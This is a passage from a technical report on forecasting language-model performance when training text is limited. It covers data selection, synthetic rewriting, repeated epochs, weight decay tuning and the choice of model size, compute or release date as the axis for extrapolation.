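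Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora from different years, at several scales up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because they could not fairly compare losses between models trained on different kinds of text. The scores were noisy, so they repeated runs with different random seeds.

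At 10¹⁹ operations, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, so a developer could get the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Improvements in models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, and simply adding a data effect to a model effect accounted for 88 percent of the variance in scores.

The growing amount of text probably contributed little to the twelvefold gain. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than OpenWebText held in 2019. If Patel and Han used anything like this ratio, they measured the benefit of choosing better pages from a wider pool. A forecaster in 2019 who fixed the corpus would have missed this gain, while one who fixed only the number of unique tokens could have allowed for it.

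Patel and Han explain why the benefit of heavy filtering may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. A very large model has spare capacity and may do better with everything that is even remotely useful, since training can separate the signal from the noise. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a big compute budget would have to make dozens of passes over it, which works worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. Leading developers make this problem worse by overtraining, using up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

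They also think the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of the work on models. Much of that work aimed to make larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. An experiment with small models can't measure this benefit, because small models rarely had those problems.

A corpus filtered to improve benchmark scores will tend to do well on benchmarks, but its advantage in predicting ordinary text could be smaller. So the twelvefold figure should not go into the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss, as if it were twelve times as many tokens. The figure does show that selection can change a lot in six years, and forecasters who assume constant selection should state that assumption. Patel and Han doubt that this change can continue without new material, because curating a fixed set can only help so much. They did not test whether synthetic text could supply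 that material.

### Whether synthetic text counts as new data

Synthetic data is training text that a model generates. Some of it clearly adds information. AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned entirely from generated attempts at geometry problems. In such domains, a program can check each output, so developers can generate many candidates and keep the correct ones. The rules of the game or the proof checker supply information that no human text contained. Epoch AI estimated that generating good enough data for a new model might take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total compute. Epoch called this estimate very speculative and left synthetic data out of its range for 2030.

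Most text has no such checker. For general pretraining, developers mainly have models rewrite existing documents, and it is less clear that this produces anything new. A faithful rewrite of an encyclopedia article states the same facts in different words.

Even so, rewriting works much better than repetition. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) mainly tested models with a tenth of the text that Chinchilla's rule recommends, from 0.8 billion tokens for a model of 400 million parameters to 4 billion for a model of 2 billion. Their method, SynPro, rephrases each document or turns it into another format, such as a question and answer. They used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting models to write well, stay faithful to the source and focus on material that the model being trained had not yet learned. Whenever training stalled,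 they updated the rewriting models and generated a new batch of text.

They measured the results in effective tokens, the amount of unique human text that would give the same score in a single pass. Repetition alone gave the smallest model 6.6 billion effective tokens, and SynPro gave it 34.1 billion, or 5.2 times as many. For the largest model, the figures were 21.8 billion and 73.9 billion, a factor of 3.4. The largest model averaged 58.6 percent on nine tasks, against 57.8 percent for a model trained on an equal amount of unique human text.

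That comparison somewhat overstates the value of the synthetic text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, the model with unique human text scored 56.5 percent, against 53.9 percent for the model with synthetic text. HellaSwag is probably the closest of the nine tasks to plain text prediction, so a forecast of loss should assume a smaller benefit from rewriting than the average suggests. The rewriters also started from an existing model, which had learned from text outside the corpus. Without extra training, that model gave answers the source did not support in 57 percent of its question-and-answer rewrites. Training for faithfulness fixed most of these errors, and 96 percent of the final rewrites passed the check.

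Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, came closer to ruling out outside help. They trained a rewriter on just 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, with the same number of parameters as the model it was meant to help. Then they taught it to follow instructions using only 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites predicted unseen text better than the best model trained on the originals alone. The best share of rewrites rose with compute, from 13 percent to 71 percent for the largest model.

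The same 5 billion tokens supported a lower loss than repetition could reach, with nothing added from outside except the 1,000 examples. The limit for a body of text therefore depends on the training method as well as the text, so a forecaster who fixes the corpus needs to say whether rewriting is allowed.

In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues assumed that human text was plentiful and used rewrites from SmolLM2, a model trained on 11 trillion tokens. They used 10²² operations to train a 22-billion-parameter model on data that was 32 percent rewrites. Its average error was 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for a model trained only on human text with the same compute. The model trained with rewrites also beat SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, using a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, so a model trained on rewrites can outperform the model that wrote them.

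But much of this gain seems to come from data outside the human corpus. The biggest improvement was on computer code, where the error fell from 1.106 to 0.694, and SmolLM2 was trained on far more code than the human corpus contained. On C4, an ordinary collection of English web pages, the error was 0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them. A forecaster who counts such rewrites as part of a fixed corpus is in effect letting the data grow.

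Rewriting also seems to have limits. In that second experiment, the best share of rewrites for predicting general text levelled off at 32 percent in the fitted law, however large the budget. At that share, rewriting stretches a supply of human text by only about half before developers have to repeat it. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, who trained more than a thousand models and found a similar optimum of around 30 percent. In that study, models trained only on rephrased text did worse than those trained on natural text. The results also depend on the starting corpus, and rewriting helped less when Roberts and colleagues used a different one.

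Other researchers disagree about what happens at larger sizes. Qin and colleagues projected in 2026 that paraphrasing would stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters, but the 22-billion-parameter run appears to refute this, at least for a mixture of that kind. A 22-billion-parameter model is still small compared with leading models. Nobody has published a version of the 5-billion-token experiment that uses 15 trillion tokens. Yu and Xiong's multiplier also did not rise steadily with model size.

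The usual objection to synthetic data is model collapse. When models repeatedly train on the output of earlier models, rare kinds of text gradually disappear and the output becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text and keeping rewrites close to their sources both reduce the problem. Yu and Xiong found that their rewrites preserved the variety of the originals much better than an untrained rewriter's did, though not completely. The risk of collapse is a good reason not to assume that synthetic data can grow without limit, but it is weak evidence against one careful round of rewriting.

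Adding synthetic tokens to D in the Chinchilla formula would be a mistake in any case, because the formula holds the irreducible loss constant. Roberts and colleagues let that loss rise or fall as the share of rewrites grows, since rewritten text differs from the text they tested the models on.

On this evidence, rewriting by a model that has seen only the fixed corpus is best treated as a training method. Text counts as growth in the data if it comes from a model with outside knowledge or if a checker has verified it.

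### Choosing an assumption

The right assumption depends on the question:

- To find out how much more a larger model could learn from the text developers already have, fix the corpus and specify the training method.
- To forecast how good models will be in a particular year, let both the amount of data and its selection improve. Developers seem to be well short of using all public text, so a constant would be too pessimistic for the next few years.
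- To judge whether a shortage of human text could stall progress, allow only human-written text and use the estimated stock, with its interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.
- To explain past progress, change one input at a time, as Patel and Han did.

A forecaster can quickly check whether there is enough data for a training run of known size by using Villalobos and colleagues' formula D = √(20C/6), where C is the number of operations and D is the number of tokens needed. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, which developers could plausibly collect. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ needs about 400 trillion, close to the whole effective stock. For larger runs, a forecaster who lets data grow has to say where the extra data would come from, such as video, private text or synthetic text.

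Epoch AI modelled a developer who is stuck at 300 trillion tokens but keeps making models larger. The gains level off at about what 100 times more compute would have achieved if data could have grown too. The Chinchilla formula implies a similar limit for any amount of text. Starting from a compute-optimal model, unlimited growth in size alone reduces loss only as much as a 50-fold increase in compute would if size and data grew together, or 56-fold with the replication's constants. At fourfold growth a year, developers add that much compute in about three years. Ten-year forecasts will therefore differ greatly depending on whether data is held fixed, unless the loss is already close to the irreducible loss, E.

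When the question is whether this kind of AI has a ceiling at all, it is better to report both the limit with fixed data and the limit with unlimited data, because nobody knows how much data there will eventually be. Both limits have to come from the same fit. DeepMind's printed constants give a limiting loss of 1.774 with data fixed at 15 trillion tokens, and the replication's constants give 1.817 with unlimited data. Someone who compared those two numbers would conclude that more data makes models worse.

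Researchers already compare training methods under different data conditions. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests an extra stage of training before ordinary pretraining with scarce text, with plentiful text, and with models trained on more text per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio. If a forecast's conclusion holds with both scarce and plentiful text, the forecaster can leave open whether data will grow. If it holds in only one of these cases, the forecast depends partly on how much data will be available, and the forecaster should say so.

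The two limits bracket the answer only for text similar to that used in the fit, because better selection or synthetic text could change E itself.

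## Choosing the quantity to extrapolate

A trend line has one quantity on its horizontal axis, but a language model's capability depends on several, including model size and training data. A forecaster therefore has to assume how the others change along the line. Two forecasters using the same formula and axis can get different answers if they make different assumptions about those other quantities.

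### The path behind a trend line

Compute is a popular axis, and the problem is easy to see there. Take a compute-optimal model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the replication's constants for the Chinchilla formula, it has about 920 billion parameters. Its developer could spend more compute on a larger model and more text together, on a larger model alone, or on more text alone. The table gives the predicted distance from the irreducible loss, E, in nats. (These figures are fresh calculations.)

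| Compute | Size and text both grow | Only size grows | Only text grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 10 times as much | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| 100 times | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 times | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

Whether the training text grows with the model or stays fixed hardly matters over a tenfold increase, so it is easy to leave unstated. The difference is large over a 10,000-fold increase: extending a line fitted to compute-optimal models that far predicts a gap of 0.013 nats, but the formula gives 0.033 if the text stays the same.

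Some forecasters do state their path. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models on 20 tokens per parameter and fitted their benchmark accuracy, Q, directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

The formula was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted accuracy on runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. But it applies at a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which requires the text to grow with the model. If the text is fixed, the ratio falls as the model grows and the formula no longer applies. The formula also can't be used to find a ceiling, because it assumes that accuracy reaches 100 percent with unlimited compute.

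*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* instead predicts loss from parameters and data. Converting the result into compute requires assuming a number of epochs. For models above about a trillion parameters, the paper assumes one, on the theory that such large models would learn everything from a text the first time and overfit, or start to memorize it, if they saw it again. If the best number of epochs were four, the compute estimate would be four times too low, even if the loss forecast was right.

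### Six candidates

When choosing a quantity to extrapolate, a forecaster can ask whether it can grow without limit, whether it keeps a definite meaning when the training data is fixed, whether outsiders can find out its value, and whether it predicts the capabilities of models the forecaster has not yet seen.

| Quantity | Grows without limit | Meaning with data fixed | Visible to outsiders | Predictive record |
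|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Yes | Clear | For open models, but often not for the leading ones | Good in combination with tokens |
| Training tokens | Only through repetition | Number of epochs | Sometimes | Good in combination with size |
| Compute | Yes | Unclear without a split between size and epochs | Through estimates, when developers disclose enough | Good over one or two orders of magnitude |
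| Effective compute | Yes | Lost, because it includes better use of data | No, researchers infer it from results | Mainly a description of past progress |
| Release date | Yes | None | Yes | Good for leading models over short periods |
| Loss | No, it falls towards a floor | Clear | When developers publish it for a known text | Good as a step between inputs and benchmarks |

Effective compute combines growth in compute with improvements in how well developers use it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates it from a model's effective size and effective data, which are the model's actual size and training data multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, the paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight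 months. At that rate, two years of better methods improve performance as much as an eightfold increase in compute.

This is a useful way to explain past progress, but it doesn't suit forecasting a limit with fixed data, because effective data grows every year even if nobody adds a word to the training set. Ho and colleagues also left the irreducible loss out of most versions of their formula because they couldn't estimate it well from their data, so those versions put no floor on the loss.

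Loss is a result of training, so a developer can't set it directly. A forecaster can use loss to predict benchmark scores, but still needs another quantity to work out how low the loss can go.

### From fixed data to model size

For a model that makes R passes over U unique tokens, training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × U × R

The argument for model size goes as follows:

1. The forecaster has fixed the unique tokens, U.
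2. Extra pretraining compute must then go into more parameters, N, or more epochs, R.
3. Each additional epoch helps less than the one before, and eventually more epochs do harm.
4. Larger models keep getting better, provided the developer adjusts the training method to prevent overfitting.
5. So N is the quantity to extrapolate, with R set to whatever works best at each size.

Developers can also spend compute on post-training, or on running a finished model longer on each problem. Both can increase capability, but they build on the pretrained model. A forecaster should consider each separately and state its expected effect.

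The first two steps are just bookkeeping. The claims about epochs and about larger models are empirical, and the evidence is stronger for the claim about epochs.

### How repetition runs out

Niklas Muennighoff and eight colleagues measured the value of training on repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied model size and the number of epochs. In another, they fixed the model and the total number of tokens it processed, and varied how many of those tokens were unique.

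The largest model in the second set had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher when it trained on 44 billion unique tokens for four epochs than when all 178 billion tokens were unique. Results got much worse with many more epochs, and in models trained for 44 epochs the loss began to rise partway through training.

Muennighoff and colleagues described the decline with a formula for effective data, D′, which takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula:

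D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here r is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. They estimated R* at about 15. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth about 10.5, and 40 are worth about 14.9. However often the text is repeated, it is never worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text. If the same constant holds at larger scales, 15 trillion unique tokens can never be worth more than about 240 trillion fresh tokens.

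Even that is too generous for ordinary training, because the formula cannot describe a loss that rises. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs with rising loss before fitting the formula. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) instead compared each run on repeated text with measured runs on fresh text. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, a model trained on its text several times ended up worse than one trained on the same text once.

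They found that a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

Chai and Xiong also found that, with the text fixed, the best number of epochs, or passes over the text, fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for a model of 2 billion. A forecaster therefore can't use epochs as a second scaling variable that grows with model size, at least not for long.

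### Whether size runs out too

The same experiments that showed the limits of repeating data seemed to show that the benefit of adding parameters runs out even sooner. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a separate decay formula for parameters, with a constant of 5.31. On that estimate, extra parameters can never raise a model's effective size above about 6.3 times the compute-optimal size for its unique text. They concluded that developers who are short of text should increase epochs slightly faster than parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal one, trained for more epochs, reached a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for the larger model.

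Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, traced the low constant to a problem with the fit. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the basic Chinchilla constants from DeepMind's runs on C4, not from their own runs, which used different tokens and training code. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variance in their single-epoch runs. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to these runs, which raised the variance explained to 99 percent and the decay constant for parameters from 5.31 to 3,294. This is so high that extra parameters lose almost no value. The refitted formula favours larger models and fewer epochs, the opposite of the original advice.

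The refit doesn't explain why the smaller model won the test at 25 billion tokens. But Lovelace and colleagues also ran tests of their own. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, they trained the model that each formula recommended:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
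| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Their formula keeps the Chinchilla terms and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × r × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and r is again the number of repeats. The penalty grows with the size of the model, so a very large model can afford hardly any repetition. For a single pass, r is zero and the penalty disappears, leaving the ordinary Chinchilla formula, in which a larger model is always better.

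That last part is doubtful. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens for a single epoch and found that those with more than 2 billion parameters did clearly worse than those with 200 million to 1 billion. They suspected the cause was poor regularization, meaning that the training methods did too little to discourage overfitting.

The usual method of this kind is weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. For *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and three colleagues at Stanford trained models of different sizes on 200 million tokens, tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate for each size. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and the loss fell with each increase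 in size from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model was 140 times bigger than the Chinchilla rule suggests for that much text.

Lovelace and colleagues found the same thing. Using 250 million unique tokens and ordinary weight decay, they doubled the compute and increased the model from 700 million to 3 billion parameters, as their formula recommended. Perplexity worsened slightly, from 22.91 to 23.13. With weight decay ten times stronger, doubling the compute improved perplexity from 21.66 to 20.34. Stronger weight decay made models worse when they were trained with little compute and without repeating any text, so a developer with plenty of text has little reason to use it.

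Chai and Xiong seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a fixed amount of unique text limits useful model size. For 500 million unique tokens, their fit puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute makes the model worse, however the developer divides it between parameters and epochs. But they used a single training recipe and didn't adjust regularization to model size, so their result is a limit for that recipe. Kim and colleagues went far past the corresponding point with less than half as much text.

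A forecaster who uses model size has to let the training method change as models grow. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines, for each model size and amount of unique text, the best loss a developer could reach by adjusting the number of epochs, the learning rate, weight decay and other regularization, regardless of compute. The number of epochs is therefore a setting to tune rather than a candidate for the scaling variable, and once the unique text is fixed, only the number of parameters, N, is left to vary.

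It also makes the forecast harder to check, since nobody can be sure they have found the best settings. If a large model does badly, size may have stopped helping, or the developer may just have used too little weight decay. All of these experiments are also small. The fixed-data runs by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues stopped at 1.4 billion parameters, and no one has published a test of the argument with trillions of unique tokens.

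### Other uses for the compute

Besides training for more epochs or using a larger model, a developer can train several models on the same text and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than their fitted curve predicts for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble could count as a large model, because its parameters add up, but a curve fitted to single models will not predict how well it does. The forecaster therefore has to say whether the forecast is for a single model or an ensemble.

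More compute also allows for a more compute-intensive training method. Xu and colleagues had their models predict each text twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. For a model of 1.4 billion parameters with 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. In experiments with 200 million to 400 million unique tokens, they estimated that the method helped about as much as 1.3 times the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* presents its extra training stage as a competitor to repetition, because both are ways to use compute after natural-language text has run out.

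Apart from ensembling, better training methods don't make good axes for extrapolation, because a developer can adopt one but can't increase it a thousandfold. The number of models in an ensemble can grow without limit, so a forecaster who allows ensembling should take both the size and the number of models to infinity.

### Older reasons for using size

Forecasters were using parameter counts before running out of text was a major concern. Epoch AI's *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* gives the basic reason, which is that scaling laws connect size to performance, so a forecast of model size is also some indication of future capabilities. Across 237 notable systems, Epoch AI found that model size grew by seven orders of magnitude from the 1950s to about 2018, and that language models then grew by another four.

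Model size was also a practical choice because developers used to publish parameter counts or describe their models in enough detail for others to work out the counts. This is less true of the leading models in 2026.

A more theoretical reason is that size limits what a model can represent. According to Lovelace and colleagues, the Chinchilla formula has a size term because a model with too few parameters can't represent all the patterns in language, no matter how much text it sees. In controlled experiments with made-up facts, language models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This supports size as a necessary condition, but it doesn't show that a model with room for more knowledge will acquire it, and a fixed body of text contains only so much knowledge.

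Model size can also be compared with brain size. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses the brain to set an upper bound on how large a model would need to be, then uses scaling laws to estimate how much data that model would need. The estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points. A forecaster who holds the data fixed would need to check that the required data exists before using such an estimate.

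Parameter counts don't compare well between different kinds of system. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, but took almost 100,000 times as much compute to train. The case for model size as the scaling variable applies to models that share the same design and training text.

### The case for compute

Compute is easier to compare between different kinds of model. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested how well compute predicts benchmark scores, using 11 model designs in 36 sizes that covered five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the smaller models' scores and used it to predict those of the larger models. For overall scores on two large benchmark collections, predictions one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points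 on average. Individual tasks were less predictable, and although more than half had errors below 10 percent, some had much larger ones.

Epoch AI's axis shows "scaled compute", the compute a developer would need to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and amount of training text. Calculating it requires both the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10²³ operations. With the replication's constants, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. The adjustment matters because many developers overtrain, using more text than is compute-optimal for the model's size.

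Scaled compute is also unsuitable for a forecast with fixed data. If a developer trains ever larger models on the same 15 trillion tokens, for one epoch each, raw compute grows without limit, but scaled compute levels off at about 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations. A forecaster who extends the curve past that point is assuming more training text, perhaps without noticing. Scaled compute works well for Epoch AI's different question, which was how benchmark scores rise as developers scale up in the usual way.

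### The case for release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared compute and release date as predictors of benchmark scores. They used scores from 38 models on six benchmarks, fitted each method to the earlier models, and tested it on the later ones. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that to predict the scores. The two measures of ability were a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. Compute was again adjusted for the split between model size and training text.

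The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points (root mean square).

| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best results overall, though Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy because there were few leading models to test on. They suggest that date works because it reflects both better methods and growing compute. But when they predicted the scores of all 38 models directly, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for date. This makes sense, because a recently released model may still be small and trained with little compute.

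They used only release date to forecast the performance of AI agents, because developers of most leading models no longer disclose training compute. This is also a good reason to use release date when predicting how well the best models will do in a year or two. But release date can't be used to extrapolate to a limit with training data held fixed, because the trend over time includes the effect of adding data.

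### A direct comparison

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether separating compute into parameters and tokens gives better predictions. The study used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model at many points during training, so the study had data for many combinations of model size and token count.

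They gave the models 128 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 128 harder ones from MATH. The score was the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. They then fitted three formulas to the scores, one based on compute, one on parameters and tokens together, and one on the probability that a model assigned to a correct written solution. To test each formula, they fitted it to the models trained with less compute and predicted the score of the model trained with the most, which had 12 billion parameters and was trained on all 300 billion tokens.

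Parameters and tokens together fitted the available models more closely than compute did, but they weren't significantly better at predicting the performance of the model trained with the most compute. Their slight advantage when models got only a few attempts disappeared with more attempts. Both methods became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The probability of the written solution predicted about as well, but its constants were much more stable and hardly changed even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute.

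Schaeffer and colleagues also proved why the first two methods should be so similar. Start with a formula that has a size term and a token term, and suppose that developers always divide their compute in the best way. The best size and the best number of tokens then both depend only on compute. Putting them back into the formula gives a single power law in compute, with the exponent

α = 1 / (1/β + 1/γ)

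where β is the exponent for size and γ is the exponent for tokens. The compute formula is therefore the two-input formula restricted to one path. With the replication's exponents for Chinchilla, 0.348 and 0.366, α is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. If the text is fixed, the models leave this path and the power law in compute stops applying.

Two formulas can also predict the next model equally well but disagree about the limit. For single attempts at GSM8K, the compute formula has a floor of about 2, so no amount of compute would raise the success rate above roughly 14 percent. The formula with parameters and tokens has a floor of 3.87, for a maximum of about 2 percent. The two formulas predicted the largest model about equally well, yet their ceilings differ more than sixfold. Modern models, with different training data and a great deal of post-training,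 solve nearly all such problems, so we can't infer much from either ceiling about language models in general.

The results also show why the number of attempts per problem at inference should be a separate axis. With about 100 attempts, the floor in the compute formula fell to almost zero on GSM8K. On MATH it was still about 0.45 after 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to a maximum of about 64 percent.

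The study gives no reason to prefer model size for short-range prediction. Size is preferable for forecasting the limit of capability with fixed training data because the forecaster can state exactly what stays the same.

### When size is the wrong axis

The argument for size assumes fixed data and fails if the data grows. If models are all trained on 20 tokens per parameter, for example, the larger ones also see more text, so a plot of loss against size shows the combined benefit of both. The plot will be a smooth curve that levels off near E, but it doesn't show that larger models could reach E without more text. Estimating a limit from size alone requires models of different sizes trained on the same text, or a formula that separates the two effects.

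The argument also fails when compute is limited. A larger model then has to train on fewer tokens, and past a certain size, losing those tokens hurts performance more than the extra parameters help. Schaeffer and colleagues derived a formula for such mismatches. With the replication's values for the Chinchilla constants, it implies that a model ten times too large for its compute budget does only as well as a balanced model with 18 percent of the compute.

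Overtraining also weakens the link between size and performance, since parameter counts can stay flat for years while models improve.

Both conditions describe leading developers in 2026 fairly well, since they still have unused text and can't afford unlimited compute. Compute or release date is therefore the better choice for forecasting the next few years. Model size is the right choice for the more hypothetical question of how good a model could become if its developer had unlimited compute but no additional text.

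## Estimating the limit from model size with the data held fixed

For a small body of text, researchers can estimate this limit by experiment. They train models of several sizes on the same text, see how the loss falls as the models grow, and extend the curve. The fullest example is *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Konwoo Kim and colleagues. Their procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Fix the unique tokens, and set aside other text from the same source for testing.
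2. Train models of several sizes on the fixed text.
3. At each size, search again for the best number of epochs, learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and weight decay.
4. Fit a power law with an asymptote to the best loss at each size.
5. Test the fit by repeating it with different random seeds and by using it to predict the loss of larger models.

The curve in the fourth step is

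L(N) = L∞ + A/N^a

where L∞ is the limit for this text. It includes the irreducible loss and the extra loss that comes from having only so much text. In the Chinchilla formula it would be E + B/D^β, but here the forecaster estimates the whole sum at once and doesn't have to assume anything about how loss depends on the amount of data. That assumption comes back as soon as someone wants the limit for a larger body of text.

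### Retuning at every size

Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text. A commercial corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times as large. Because their corpus was so small, they could train models far larger than Chinchilla's rule suggests for it, with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

With the standard recipe, including the usual weight decay of 0.1, making the model about ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than the second largest. The best loss was about 3.75. The models were overfitting. When every size trained for four epochs, larger models had lower loss on the training text but higher loss on unseen text. Because the curve for unseen text turns upward, it has no asymptote to fit. A forecaster with only these results would have concluded that, with 200 million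 tokens, going beyond about 600 million parameters doesn't help.

Tuning weight decay restored steady gains. The table shows the best settings at each size and the loss from the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to the results.

| | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
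| Loss on the fitted curve | 3.78 | 3.60 | 3.51 | 3.47 |

Larger models needed more weight decay and fewer epochs. To find these settings, Kim and colleagues considered only certain values, such as powers of two for the number of epochs, and started from a best guess. They then trained a model for every neighbouring setting, moved to the best one and repeated this until no neighbour did better.

They also tried two shortcuts. When they tuned weight decay on the smallest model and used that value at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. When they did the same with the number of epochs, the loss did fall steadily, but it levelled off much sooner. The second shortcut is more dangerous for a forecaster, because the curve looks good but its asymptote is too high.

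Another mistake is judging a run before it has finished. With strong weight decay, the loss falls slowly for most of training and then drops quickly near the end, so a run that looks like a failure halfway through can still end with a lower loss than the others.

Other groups have confirmed that weight decay matters this much. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut overfitting by about 70 percent. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. After a single pass, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 72 million, with a loss of 5.30 compared to 4.87. After they tuned epochs, learning rate and weight decay, the larger model did better, with a loss of 3.34 compared to 3.62.

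Xu and colleagues also showed that poor tuning can distort comparisons between designs. Earlier studies had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, beat ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues found the same at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two designs are roughly level. Someone estimating limits from the undertuned models could have credited the diffusion design with an advantage that came mostly from the settings.

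The measured losses are upper bounds on the lowest loss the text allows at each model size, because there are always more settings to tune and better tuning can only lower the best loss. Kim and colleagues, for example, kept the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes between adjustments, at 64. Smaller batches had worked better in their tests, and 64 was the smallest their hardware could practically handle. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) instead tunes the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each batch size.

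### The fitted limit

The fitted curve for 200 million tokens, with N in billions of parameters, is

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

For a model of 0.3 billion parameters, N^1.02 is 0.293, so the second term is 0.17 and the predicted loss is 3.60. The measured loss was about 3.58, and rounding in the coefficient 0.05 is enough to explain the difference. For 1.4 billion parameters, N^1.02 is 1.41, so the second term is 0.035 and the predicted loss is about 3.47. With unlimited parameters, the loss would be 3.43.

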